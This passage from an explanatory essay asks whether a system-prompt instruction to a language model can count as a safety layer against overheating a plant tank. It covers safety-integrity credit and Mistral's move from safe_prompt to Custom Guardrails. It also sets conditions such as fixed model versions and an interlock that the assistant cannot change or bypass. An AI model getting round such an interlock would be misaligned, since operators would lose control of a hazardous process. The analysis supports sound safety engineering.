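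Mistral has since deprecated the setting and recommends Custom Guardrails, which lets customers choose categories of content and set a threshold for each. Its stated reason is greater control, so the change is not evidence that the prompt had failed. But a customer can record and test a threshold separately, while the text of safe_prompt was only a general request to be careful.

Even a separate guardrail of this kind would be the wrong safeguard for the tank, because a filter that checks only the text does not measure the temperature.

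### What an assessor could accept

An assessor should give the heater instruction no credit if the model can start the overheating, if the supplier can change the model without notice, or if another credited safeguard depends on the same model or thermometer. The instruction should also get no credit if the calculation already uses a lower demand rate because of the prompt.

The indirect benefit is much easier to accept. The plant has to show that it meets its safety target with the heater instruction deleted, and that the assistant cannot change or bypass the interlock. The plant then doesn't need to assign the prompt a probability of failure on demand (PFD). It can still expect the prompt to reduce blocked commands and interrupted batches, and it should investigate any rise in blocked commands.

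A factor of ten is conceivable under narrower conditions:

- The dangerous request comes from a person, and the model's only part in preventing the accident is to refuse it.
- The software supplies a current temperature from a sensor that no other credited safeguard uses.
- The plant runs a fixed version of the model and blocks its access to the heater after any change until it has passed the tests again.
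- Enough independent, realistic tests support a PFD below 0.1 for the whole function, with an allowance for kinds of request that nobody foresaw.
- Staff repeat the tests regularly, and someone else audits the results.

Even then, the assessor could reasonably refuse the credit, because granting it would mean applying rules written for operators and controllers to a language model. For the heater, meeting these conditions would take more work than fitting a better interlock. The credit would be more useful for a hazard that no interlock can detect, such as a dangerous new recipe. But the plant would have no simple program to decide whether the model had passed each test, so a PFD of 0.1 would be much harder to demonstrate.
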